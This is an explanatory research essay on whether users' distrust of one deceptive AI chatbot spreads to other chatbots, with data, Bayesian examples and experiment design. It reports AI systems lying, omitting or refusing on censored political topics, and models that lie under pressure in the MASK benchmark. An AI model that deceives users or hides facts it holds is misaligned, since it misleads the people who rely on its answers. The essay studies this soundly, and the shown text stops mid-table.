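# Whether distrust of one deceptive AI system spreads to AI answers in general

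## The question, a real case and the terms needed

People ask AI chatbots factual questions and often can't easily check the answers. Some answers are wrong, and a few are wrong because a company or a government wants them to be. A user who finds out that one system has misled them may distrust only that system, or may also come to distrust the company's other products, other AI systems from the same country, or AI answers in general. Research relevant to how far distrust spreads comes from several fields, including the psychology of lying, marketing studies of product scandals, and experiments on how people react when an algorithm fails.

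A user who asks a Chinese chatbot about Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017, may get a false answer or an evasive one. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that one Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. In *Controlling information in the age of AI* (2025), Reporters Without Borders describes testing three Chinese chatbots and getting no information about Liu from any of them. When the testers asked one of the three, DeepSeek, to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, but the whole text vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" came up.

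Suppose the user now looks Liu up in an encyclopedia. They might come to distrust any of the following:

- Answers on that topic. The user stops asking the chatbot about Chinese politics and keeps using it for recipes and code.
- The company behind the chatbot, along with its other products, and nobody else. This is provider-level distrust.
- Every AI system from the same country, which is country-level distrust.
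- AI systems as a kind, whoever makes them. This is category-level distrust.

"Offender" means the AI system, company or person that lied or failed. A user can hold several of these attitudes at once and to different degrees. For example, they might stop using DeepSeek entirely and become slightly warier of ChatGPT.

### How often Chinese models mislead

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine large language models, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. Four of the models came from China and five from the United States. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu's supplement lists all the questions, which are plain requests for information about subjects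 such as Tank Man, the Great Firewall and the 14th Dalai Lama. The researchers asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. The results for questions in Chinese were as follows.

| Model | Country | Refusals (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10 | 9 |
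| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | US | 0 to 2.4 | 6 to 10 |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | US | 1.3 to 2.8 | not measured |

In the last column, Pan and Xu count a response as completely inaccurate if it fails to convey the key parts of the correct answer, so a response about the journalist Gao Yu must mention her arrest. Some responses failed by disputing the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the essential fact or invented something, as with Liu. Ordinary mistakes also count, and the American models' 6 to 10 percent roughly indicates how common they are. DeepSeek's excess over the American models, about 12 to 16 points, is therefore closer to a rate of lying than its full 22 percent, though it still mixes inventions with omissions and with gaps in what the model learned.

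In another respect, the figures understate the problem. Refusals do not count as inaccurate, but they appear to remain in the total used to calculate the percentage. If so, BaiChuan answered about 40 percent of the questions and got roughly a fifth of those answers wrong, while DeepSeek got about a third of its answers wrong.

The four Chinese models also differ a good deal. In the supplement's regression, only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek have significantly higher inaccuracy rates than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan users would mostly run into refusals, while DeepSeek users would get both refusals and a fair number of misleading answers.

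Pan and Xu suspect that government rules cause the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. Since 2023 China has required companies to keep politically sensitive content out of their models' output. The two groups of models were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas weaker engineering or different customers should have produced a similar gap there too. Chinese training text explains the gap at most partly, because switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. But the study is observational, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have established the cause. They also tested the models through the programming interface, which may behave differently from the apps most people use, and the models date from 2023 and early 2025.

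*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports similar, more recent figures from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots. Most of the difference came from the Chinese chatbots declining to respond.

A second study, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), examined what DeepSeek-R1 includes in its reasoning but leaves out of its answers. The researchers took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could check both for a topic's keywords. Only 12 topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank. For 72 topics (11.1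 percent), the keywords appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage. The omissions were most frequent on legal institutions, politics and history, and the researchers found none on technology or the environment.

Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the time, and Qiu and colleagues found a rate of 1.9 percent. The gap is partly due to different definitions of refusal. Pan and Xu count a short apology, while Qiu and colleagues count only errors and blanks, so they would include a polite request to change the subject among their 72 hidden omissions. Some of those 72 may therefore be open refusals. Even so, the refusals and the 72 together make up only 13 percent of the topics, so the choice of topics and the wording of the request must also matter.

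Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 model to see what answer V3 would produce from it. R1's answers often lacked words that V3's contained, such as "objective", "fact" and "transparency". Since DeepSeek made both models, this comparison probably misses whatever both leave out.

### America.gov

China's rules are unusually explicit, but other governments can also back a chatbot's answers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a US government site with a chatbot that draws on official federal sources. Its first answers contradicted him. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists examples collected by CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale. The chatbot gave the certified result of the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, and answered that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025.

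The site's answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). A repeated question about the 2020 election now got the reply that the site could not answer "political questions", and reporters got the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached. The next day Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it no longer debunked the president.

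The reports differ on how much changed. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, got an answer about grocery prices on the first morning, a refusal in the afternoon, and answers to similar questions again by the evening. On the second day, Dale could get nothing on inflation. That same day, Agence France-Presse, whose report appeared as The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), got a flat rebuttal of the claim that the country had its "worst inflation ever" under Biden. Both got refusals about the 2020 election. The agency said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. When reporters asked about the corrections, the White House neither confirmed nor denied a deliberate change, replying in an unsigned email that the site would keep receiving updates with "the most accurate information from the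 federal government".

None of these reports describes the chatbot giving a false answer after the change. It stopped answering some questions, and users could see that it had. "The provider" can also be hard to identify. Joe Gebbia, who led the work, said the site's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. A disappointed user could blame the White House, Google, SpaceXAI, or all three.

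### False statements, omissions, refusals and errors

These cases contain four kinds of bad answer. A false statement asserts something untrue. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. A silent omission leaves out what the user asked about without saying so, though it may contain nothing false. An open refusal tells the user that there will be no answer. An honest error is also untrue, but it comes from missing or muddled information and nobody intended it.

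A user who sees a single false answer can't tell whether it is an honest error, but researchers can find out by asking many times. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the Falun Gong religious movement, but occasionally answered correctly. The correct information was therefore in the models, and training had suppressed it. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. The study does not show how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers deliberately kept only the 100 of 960 questions on which the answers were least accurate.

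When people say an AI lied, they mean that it gave a false answer although it had the correct one. Users don't need to settle whether a machine can intend to deceive before they distrust it, since the intention may be the developer's or the regulator's. The distinction between a lie and a mistake matters because people may judge dishonesty more harshly than incompetence.

Users also notice some kinds of answer more easily than others. A refusal is visible at once, but an omission can pass for a complete answer, and a user who never notices it has no reason for distrust. Pan and Xu similarly argue that censorship by a chatbot is harder to recognise than a blocked page, because the user nearly always gets some kind of reply. Users who know least about the subject have the most to lose because they cannot see what is missing, whereas people who already know about Tiananmen may be asking mainly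 to test the system.

### Testimony, trust and reliance

Philosophers use "testimony" for what a person learns by taking someone else's word for it, without having seen the evidence. Most people who know what happened in Beijing in June 1989 learned it this way. Chatbot users take a chatbot's word in the same way, although philosophers dispute whether software can testify in the full sense.

Trust is the readiness to accept an answer on that basis. It involves expecting that the source is able to get the matter right and is not trying to mislead. Reliance means acting on the answer, whatever one thinks of the source. People can rely on an answer without trusting it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a study in which people carried out computer security tasks with a chatbot that gave some bad advice, and some of them followed advice they doubted. But after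 poor navigation advice and then incorrect advice about passwords, one pilot participant's trust was "shattered", and they stopped trusting the chatbot at all. Neither a survey about trust nor a count of users would be enough to identify people who complain about a chatbot and go on using it.

### Why the level of distrust matters

The difference between provider-level and category-level distrust matters a lot to an honest company. If people distrust only the company that deceived them, its competitors lose nothing and may even gain its customers. If people conclude that all chatbots lie, an honest company loses users over something it did not do and cannot correct. It also has less reason to spend money on accuracy, because customers who expect every chatbot to mislead them will not pay more for one that doesn't.

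Users can distrust AI answers too broadly or too narrowly. If they distrust too broadly, they miss good answers. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test with 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard built from false narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. Someone who switched from chatbots back to search engines after one lie would probably have done worse on those questions.

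Distrusting only Chinese chatbots may be too narrow. The Western chatbots in NewsGuard's audit still failed about a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of such bias in every model it covered. Fortune (2026) reported research in which American models, too, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The likely cause is Chinese state media in the training data, and the research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

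Country of origin is a rough guide for Chinese models as well. The DeepSeek model in Albergotti's report denied the detention camps, but a model derived from it acknowledged them. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Reporters Without Borders, by contrast, found that the three chatbots it tested gave nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Companies outside China also build products on Chinese models, so a user who avoids Chinese chatbots may unknowingly get answers from a Chinese model.

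## How far distrust should spread, and how to measure whether it has

One company's lie is evidence about other companies only if the same cause could be at work in all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the lie should change a user's trust in the others. The probabilities below are invented, so the final percentages matter less than what makes them rise or fall.

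### What company A's lie implies about company B

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that deception is industry-wide, meaning that AI companies generally build chatbots that mislead people when it suits the company. In that case each company deceives its users with probability 0.6. Otherwise only the occasional rogue does it, and the probability for each company is 0.05. Before any news, the chance that company A deceives its users is

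0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

Company B has the same 16 percent chance. The user then learns that A lied. Industry-wide deception accounted for 0.12 of the original 0.16, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. The chance that B deceives becomes

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4625,

or about 46 percent. Nobody has found out anything about B, yet the user has good reason to trust it much less. Category-level distrust is therefore not a mistake in itself.

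The size of the jump depends mainly on how much more likely a company is to lie in a deceptive industry than in an honest one. Here it is 12 times as likely. If each company in an honest industry still deceived with probability 0.3, A's lie would raise the probability that B deceives only from 36 to 40 percent. With the original numbers, if an auditor then catches a third company lying after A's lie, B's probability rises from 46 to 59 percent. If the audit clears the third company, it falls to 36 percent.

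### When the offender's country explains the lie

Now suppose that A's country has a censorship law that makes each model there lie with probability 0.9, whether or not deception is industry-wide. B's country has no such law. A can now lie for either reason. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual rule for combining independent causes, the "noisy-or", which multiplies the chances that each cause fails to produce the effect and subtracts the result from 1. In a deceptive industry, A lies with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. In an honest one, it lies with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905.

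If the user knows for certain that the law applies, the chance that A lies is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.916 before any news. Learning that A lied raises the probability of industry-wide deception only from 0.2 to 0.192 / 0.916, or about 0.21. The estimate for B rises from 16 to 16.5 percent.

The known local cause limits the inference because A would very probably have lied even in an honest industry. Psychologists call this explaining away. Cruz and colleagues illustrate it with a fever that three kinds of mosquito carry. A patient with the fever should think it more likely that each kind has bitten them. If a test then shows that one kind did, the patient should think bites from the other two less likely again, because the confirmed bite already explains the fever.

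When the law is certain, the news changes little inside A's country either, raising the chance that another model there, C, deceives its users from 91.6 to 91.7 percent. A user who knows about the law should have distrusted C on censored subjects before anyone caught A.

Most users are less sure what the law in another country requires. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the law applies. There are four possible situations.

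| Deception industry-wide? | Law applies? | Probability before | Chance that A lies | Product | Probability after A's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.0576 | 0.149 |
| Yes | No | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.0840 | 0.217 |
| No | Yes | 0.24 | 0.905 | 0.2172 | 0.562 |
| No | No | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.0280 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.3868, so A and C both start with a 39 percent chance of deceiving. Dividing each product by 0.3868 gives the last column. The probability of the law rises from 30 to 71 percent, and that of industry-wide deception from 20 to 37 percent. To find C's new chance of deceiving, the user multiplies each number in the last column by the chance of a lie in that situation and adds the results, which gives 79 percent. B's chance depends only on whether deception is industry-wide, so it is 0.366 × 0.6 + 0.634 × 0.05, or 25 percent. An uncertain user should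 lose a lot of trust in models from A's country and a little in models from elsewhere.

This assumes that the law and industry-wide deception are unrelated. Cruz and colleagues point out that explaining away can weaken or reverse when causes tend to occur together. For example, if two kinds of mosquito nearly always bite together, learning of one bite makes the other more likely. Governments may copy one another's controls on chatbots, and companies could reuse a filter built for one government for another. A user who believes either has reason to let more distrust spread abroad than the example allows.

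People also don't fully follow this rule. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reviews experiments in which students learned a few invented causal relations and then judged probabilities. They explained away much less than the rule requires. They also treated two effects of a common cause as informative about each other even when they already knew whether the cause was present. In the AI case, that would mean thinking worse of B after A's lie even when they know that deception is not industry-wide. Both errors would spread distrust too far. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists a third common error, drawing inferences too cautiously, which would limit the spread. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that users revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy at roughly half the Bayesian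 rate. Experiments on AI lies are needed to show which error has the larger effect.

### The spillover ratio

The spillover ratio is the change in judgment of the other systems divided by the change in judgment of the offender. It can be used to compare people with the Bayesian example, or one experiment with another. If trust in the offender falls by 20 points and trust in another system falls by 5, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 0 means that trust in the other systems did not change, and a ratio of 1 means that it fell as much as trust in the offender. The ratio is negative if there is a contrast effect, in which a rival gains trust because the offender lost it.

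In the Bayesian example, the user ends up certain that A lied, so the change for A is 100 percent minus its starting probability.

| User's belief about a law in A's country | Other system | Before (%) | After (%) | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | B, abroad | 16 | 46 | 0.36 |
| 30 percent likely | C, same country | 39 | 79 | 0.65 |
| 30 percent likely | B, abroad | 16 | 25 | 0.15 |
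| Certain | C, same country | 91.6 | 91.7 | 0.01 |
| Certain | B, abroad | 16 | 16.5 | 0.06 |

The right ratio depends on what the user knows. Good reasoning leads a user who has never heard of the law to a ratio of 0.36, but that ratio is about six times too high for a user who knows the law applies. An experiment that measures only the ratio can't distinguish these two users, so researchers also have to ask participants why they think A lied and how likely they thought it was that other systems would do the same.

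The ratio has a convenient property. When two companies start out equally likely to lie, the ratio for a perfect reasoner equals the correlation between their lies, a number that is 0 if one company's lying gives no information about the other's and 1 if they always lie or stay honest together. How far distrust ought to spread is therefore partly a factual question about how alike AI systems are. (How alike people believe they are, their perceived homogeneity, is a separate matter.)

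### How alike real models' errors are

Nobody has measured how strongly companies' lies correlate, but several groups have measured how strongly models' errors do. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

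Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So someone who switches from one leading chatbot to another because of an honest error may get the same error again.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the paper's formula, three judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated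 among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause of these correlations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome, 0 or 1, from every model's forecast. Even forecasters who knew nothing and guessed near 50 percent would therefore have correlated errors.

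How often models make the same mistake depends heavily on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same problems to a panel of models from different companies and counted how often they all agreed on one wrong answer. This never happened on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but it happened on 3 percent of graduate-level science questions and 14 percent of a broad knowledge test, although the knowledge test offers a fixed set of options, which makes wrong answers more likely to match. Shared mistakes seem to be a bigger problem in law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

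### Why shared errors do not establish shared deception

Language models share much of their training material, so they can make the same mistakes without any of them being deceptive. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar designs as possible reasons for the correlation. Some of the shared material is propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data for Uyghur. A developer that collects all the Uyghur text it can find may train a model on a government's claims without intending to deceive anyone.

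Also, the correlations show that two models tend to fail on the same questions, whereas the Bayesian example is about whether one company deceiving its users makes it more likely that another does. If two companies deceived people about entirely different subjects, their models' errors would hardly correlate.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test to distinguish lies from honest errors. They first ask a model about a fact while pressuring it to misstate that fact, for example by having it write on behalf of someone the truth would embarrass. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. A model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and is merely wrong if it gives the same false answer both times. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

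Most of the models in that study, which date from early 2025 and before, lied in more than a third of the cases. That is some evidence of a weakness common to the whole category. But the pressure came from the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about whether companies set out to mislead their users.

The evidence that models lie about censored subjects comes from one country, China. Casademunt and colleagues showed that Alibaba's models had information that they usually withheld. They saw the same mixture of falsehoods and occasional correct answers in models from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax. This fits a local cause, like the law in the example.

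Two studies from 2026 try to separate local causes from shared ones. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes how a model behaves. They described conflicts between two countries and made each model choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their maker's country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to strongly favouring China, while the American and French models moved against China. But Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China, and seven companies is a small sample.

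In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that interpret images, seven from China and two from elsewhere, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive pictures. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds that a model would advance the Chinese government's account. This happened in every model, including the two from outside China. The Chinese models advanced that account more often in both languages, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on which AI judge scored the answers. Bladon and Bent found no consistent effect of language, possibly because a forced choice between two countries leaves less room for one than a free description does.

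Therefore, a user who learns that a Chinese chatbot distorted a political event has good reason to distrust other Chinese chatbots on such subjects. They also have a weaker reason to be careful with any chatbot when asking in Chinese. Neither study gives them much reason to think an American company is lying to them.

### What an experiment has to include

Measuring actual spillover requires at least two randomly assigned groups. One group learns that A lied, while the control group reads a text of similar length about A that mentions no failure. Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in trust came from the lie, an unrelated news story, or answering a series of questions about whether AI is reliable. Everyone then rates their trust in A, another system from A's country, a system from abroad, and a source unrelated to AI, such as a printed encyclopedia.

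Suppose that, compared with the control group, people who learned of the lie trust A 20 points less on a 100-point scale, C 10 points less, B 5 points less and the encyclopedia 1 point less. The spillover ratio is 0.5 within the country (C) and 0.25 abroad (B). The encyclopedia's ratio of 0.05 suggests that little of this is general cynicism. If trust in the encyclopedia had also fallen 5 points, the fall for B would not be evidence of category-level distrust, because people would have become warier of everything.

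Researchers need to choose the non-AI source carefully because trust in it can change too. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Some readers saw material on how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Trust can also rise. In two experiments reported in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, people who saw coverage of misinformation trusted news on social media less and print news more. Subtracting the change for print from the change for social media would overstate the loss of trust in news on social media. It is safer to publish both changes and to use more than one non-AI source.

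The ratio of the drop in trust for other AI systems to the drop for the deceptive one can mislead when people already had little trust in the deceptive system. If Americans already rate DeepSeek near the bottom of the scale, news that it lied can lower its rating by only a few points, so a small drop for ChatGPT produces a large ratio. A study should report both changes as well as the ratio, because the ratio means little unless trust in the deceptive system clearly fell.

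### Reliance and lasting effects

Ratings measure how much people say they trust an AI system, which is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the paper also reports negative correlations within individual experimental conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall correlation.

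People can keep relying on an AI assistant even when its advice is consistently bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some participants had a helpful assistant, which always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. When they did not see the correct answer, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent.

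A study of spillover must make sure participants learn about A's lie, since many would not notice it by themselves. If researchers reveal whether B's answers are correct as they go along, participants will start judging B on its own record, and any distrust carried over from A will fade. Researchers should therefore measure spillover on B's first few answers, before giving any feedback. B should give both right and wrong answers, so that researchers can tell whether participants have become better at spotting errors or just reject everything B suggests.

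People are usually most suspicious right after reading about a lie, and a questionnaire given then can't show whether the suspicion lasts. Researchers need to question the same people again some weeks later or track their behavior. In the newspaper experiment, which tracked behavior, readers said they trusted the paper less, but their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 percent right after the survey. Five months later, the paper had kept 1.1 percent more subscribers in the group that saw the material on AI images, and that group's cancellation rate was about a third lower. The trust questions alone would have shown only damage. Campante and colleagues suggest that misinformation makes a relatively reliable source more valuable even to people who trust it less. An honest AI company might benefit in the same way.

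### How many participants a study needs

Spillover is usually smaller than the damage to the offender, so a study can easily miss it. Researchers express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A study has 80 percent power if it would detect an effect of a given size four times out of five. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people required in each of two groups is

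n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounds the 15.7 up to 16 to make the rule easy to remember. Detecting an effect of d = 0.35 takes about 128 people per group, d = 0.2 takes 392, and d = 0.1, the size of the fall in trust in the newspaper experiment, takes 1,570.

Small spillover ratios take large samples to detect because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to d squared. Suppose a lie lowers trust in A by d = 0.8, which a study can detect with 25 people per group. If the spillover ratio is 0.25 and ratings of both systems vary equally, the effect on B is d = 0.2. Detecting that takes 392 people per group, about 16 times as many. A study with only enough people to detect the effect on A will often find a large drop in trust in A and "no significant effect" on B, even when a quarter of the distrust has spread.

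Studies that compare two spillovers need even more people. To test whether distrust spreads further from an AI offender than from a human one, researchers need four groups (a lie and a control for each kind of offender). For the same d, each group must be twice as large, with about 31.4 / d² people. If ratings collected beforehand correlate at 0.7 with the later ratings, adjusting for them cuts the required number roughly in half.

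With 100 people per group, a study has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, so failing to find one is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Even with 128 per group, an estimate of exactly zero has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.25. This would rule out a large spillover but not one of d = 0.2, which across a billion users could still matter a good deal to an honest company.

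## Whether a lie costs more trust than a mistake or a refusal

Researchers distinguish competence violations, in which someone loses trust through inability or error, from integrity violations, in which they lose it through dishonesty. An accountant who files a wrong tax return may have misunderstood the rules or cheated. The return is the same in both cases, but a client who learns the reason will expect different things from the accountant next year. A chatbot that gives a false account of Liu Xiaobo's life could likewise be badly informed or censored.

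### Why one lie can outweigh several honest answers

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference with a theory that the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer published in 1979. According to the theory, people assume that a skilled person can do badly when they don't try, but an unskilled person can't do very well. They therefore treat one poor performance as weak evidence of inability and one excellent performance as strong evidence of ability.

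With honesty, by contrast, people assume that an honest person never cheats, but that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays or when somebody is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character but give little weight to one honest act. In Kim and colleagues' example, people still see someone who embezzled once as an embezzler, even after years without another theft.

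Bayes' rule gives the same result if those assumptions are right. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that on sensitive subjects an honest chatbot lies in 1 percent of its answers and a dishonest one in 50 percent. One lie raises the probability of dishonesty from 50 to 98 percent, and it takes six truthful answers on those subjects to bring the probability back below 50. Now suppose a capable chatbot gets 20 percent of hard questions wrong and a poor one 80 percent. One mistake raises the probability that the chatbot is poor from 50 to 80 percent, but one right answer to another hard question brings it back to 50.

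The theory describes beliefs about people and may not apply well to machines. For example, a chatbot that follows a censorship law can consistently lie about a few subjects and answer everything else truthfully. Outside the laboratory, users may also mistake a lie for an error, or an error for a lie.

### The same wrong tax return, by mistake or on purpose

Kim and colleagues kept the misdeed constant and varied only the reason for it. Students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a videotaped job interview. In it, the recruiter told the applicant that people at her last firm had said she filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and others that she had done it intentionally. In a pilot study, 71 students rated her on 7-point scales just before and just after the accusation.

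| Rating | Accused of a mistake | Accused of doing it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 5.64 to 2.68 | 5.57 to 3.68 |
| Her integrity | 5.32 to 3.51 | 5.11 to 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 to 3.26 | 4.84 to 2.00 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 to 2.43 | 3.63 to 2.15 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 3.92 to 2.40 | 3.77 to 1.96 |

The likelihood of hiring her fell by 2.8 points after the accusation of dishonesty and by 2.0 after the accusation of incompetence. Willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points in both groups. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effects of the two accusations differed, but a rough calculation from their published statistics suggests that the gap in hiring is bigger than chance would usually produce. The accusation of dishonesty therefore damaged trust more, though not on every measure, and the accusation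 of incompetence also damaged it badly.

In the first main experiment, 200 students also saw the applicant respond. She either apologized, took responsibility and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. After the accusation of incompetence, the apology worked slightly better (a hiring rating of 4.56, against 4.22 for the denial). After the accusation of dishonesty, the denial worked better (4.45, against 3.57 for the apology). An apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. People can believe that someone will learn the tax code, but if they think that only dishonest people cheat, the admission hurts the applicant more than the promise helps her.

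A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When the ruling was guilty, a false denial turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. An applicant who had made a mistake and admitted it scored 4.60 for integrity. One who had made the same mistake and denied it scored 2.62, about the same as an applicant who had falsified the return on purpose.

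The second experiment also contains the best evidence against a large penalty for dishonesty. When guilty applicants apologized, students were nearly as willing to hire one who had cheated (4.07) as one who had made a mistake (4.21). They thought the cheat had much less integrity but considerably more skill. The false return had also saved the client tax without harming the imaginary manager. But a user whom a chatbot deceives is the victim, and wants true answers from it above all, so the hiring scores probably understate how much trust an AI company would lose over a lie.

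The usual advice to companies is to apologize. Fuoli et al. contrast this with the experiments on individuals, which consistently favor denial after an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. Denial would be risky for an AI company, because anybody can ask its chatbot the same question a hundred times and publish the answers. If the company denies censoring the chatbot and the answers show otherwise, it is in the same position as the applicant whose denial turned out to be false.

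### Whether trust comes back

The accountant experiments measured trust once, within minutes. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed it over seven rounds of a game with real money. In each round a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner's choices, which were to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. All 262 participants, nearly all of student age, saw these choices, including those who had kept their money.

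Half of the participants were also lied to. Before the first round, their partner wrote that they would return $12, and before the second, that they really would this time. The other half lost out in the same way without being promised anything. The table compares the two groups when the partner sent no further message. Its figures come from a statistical model that closely matches the participants' actual choices.

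| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passing the money, deceived group minus the other (percentage points) | +35 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

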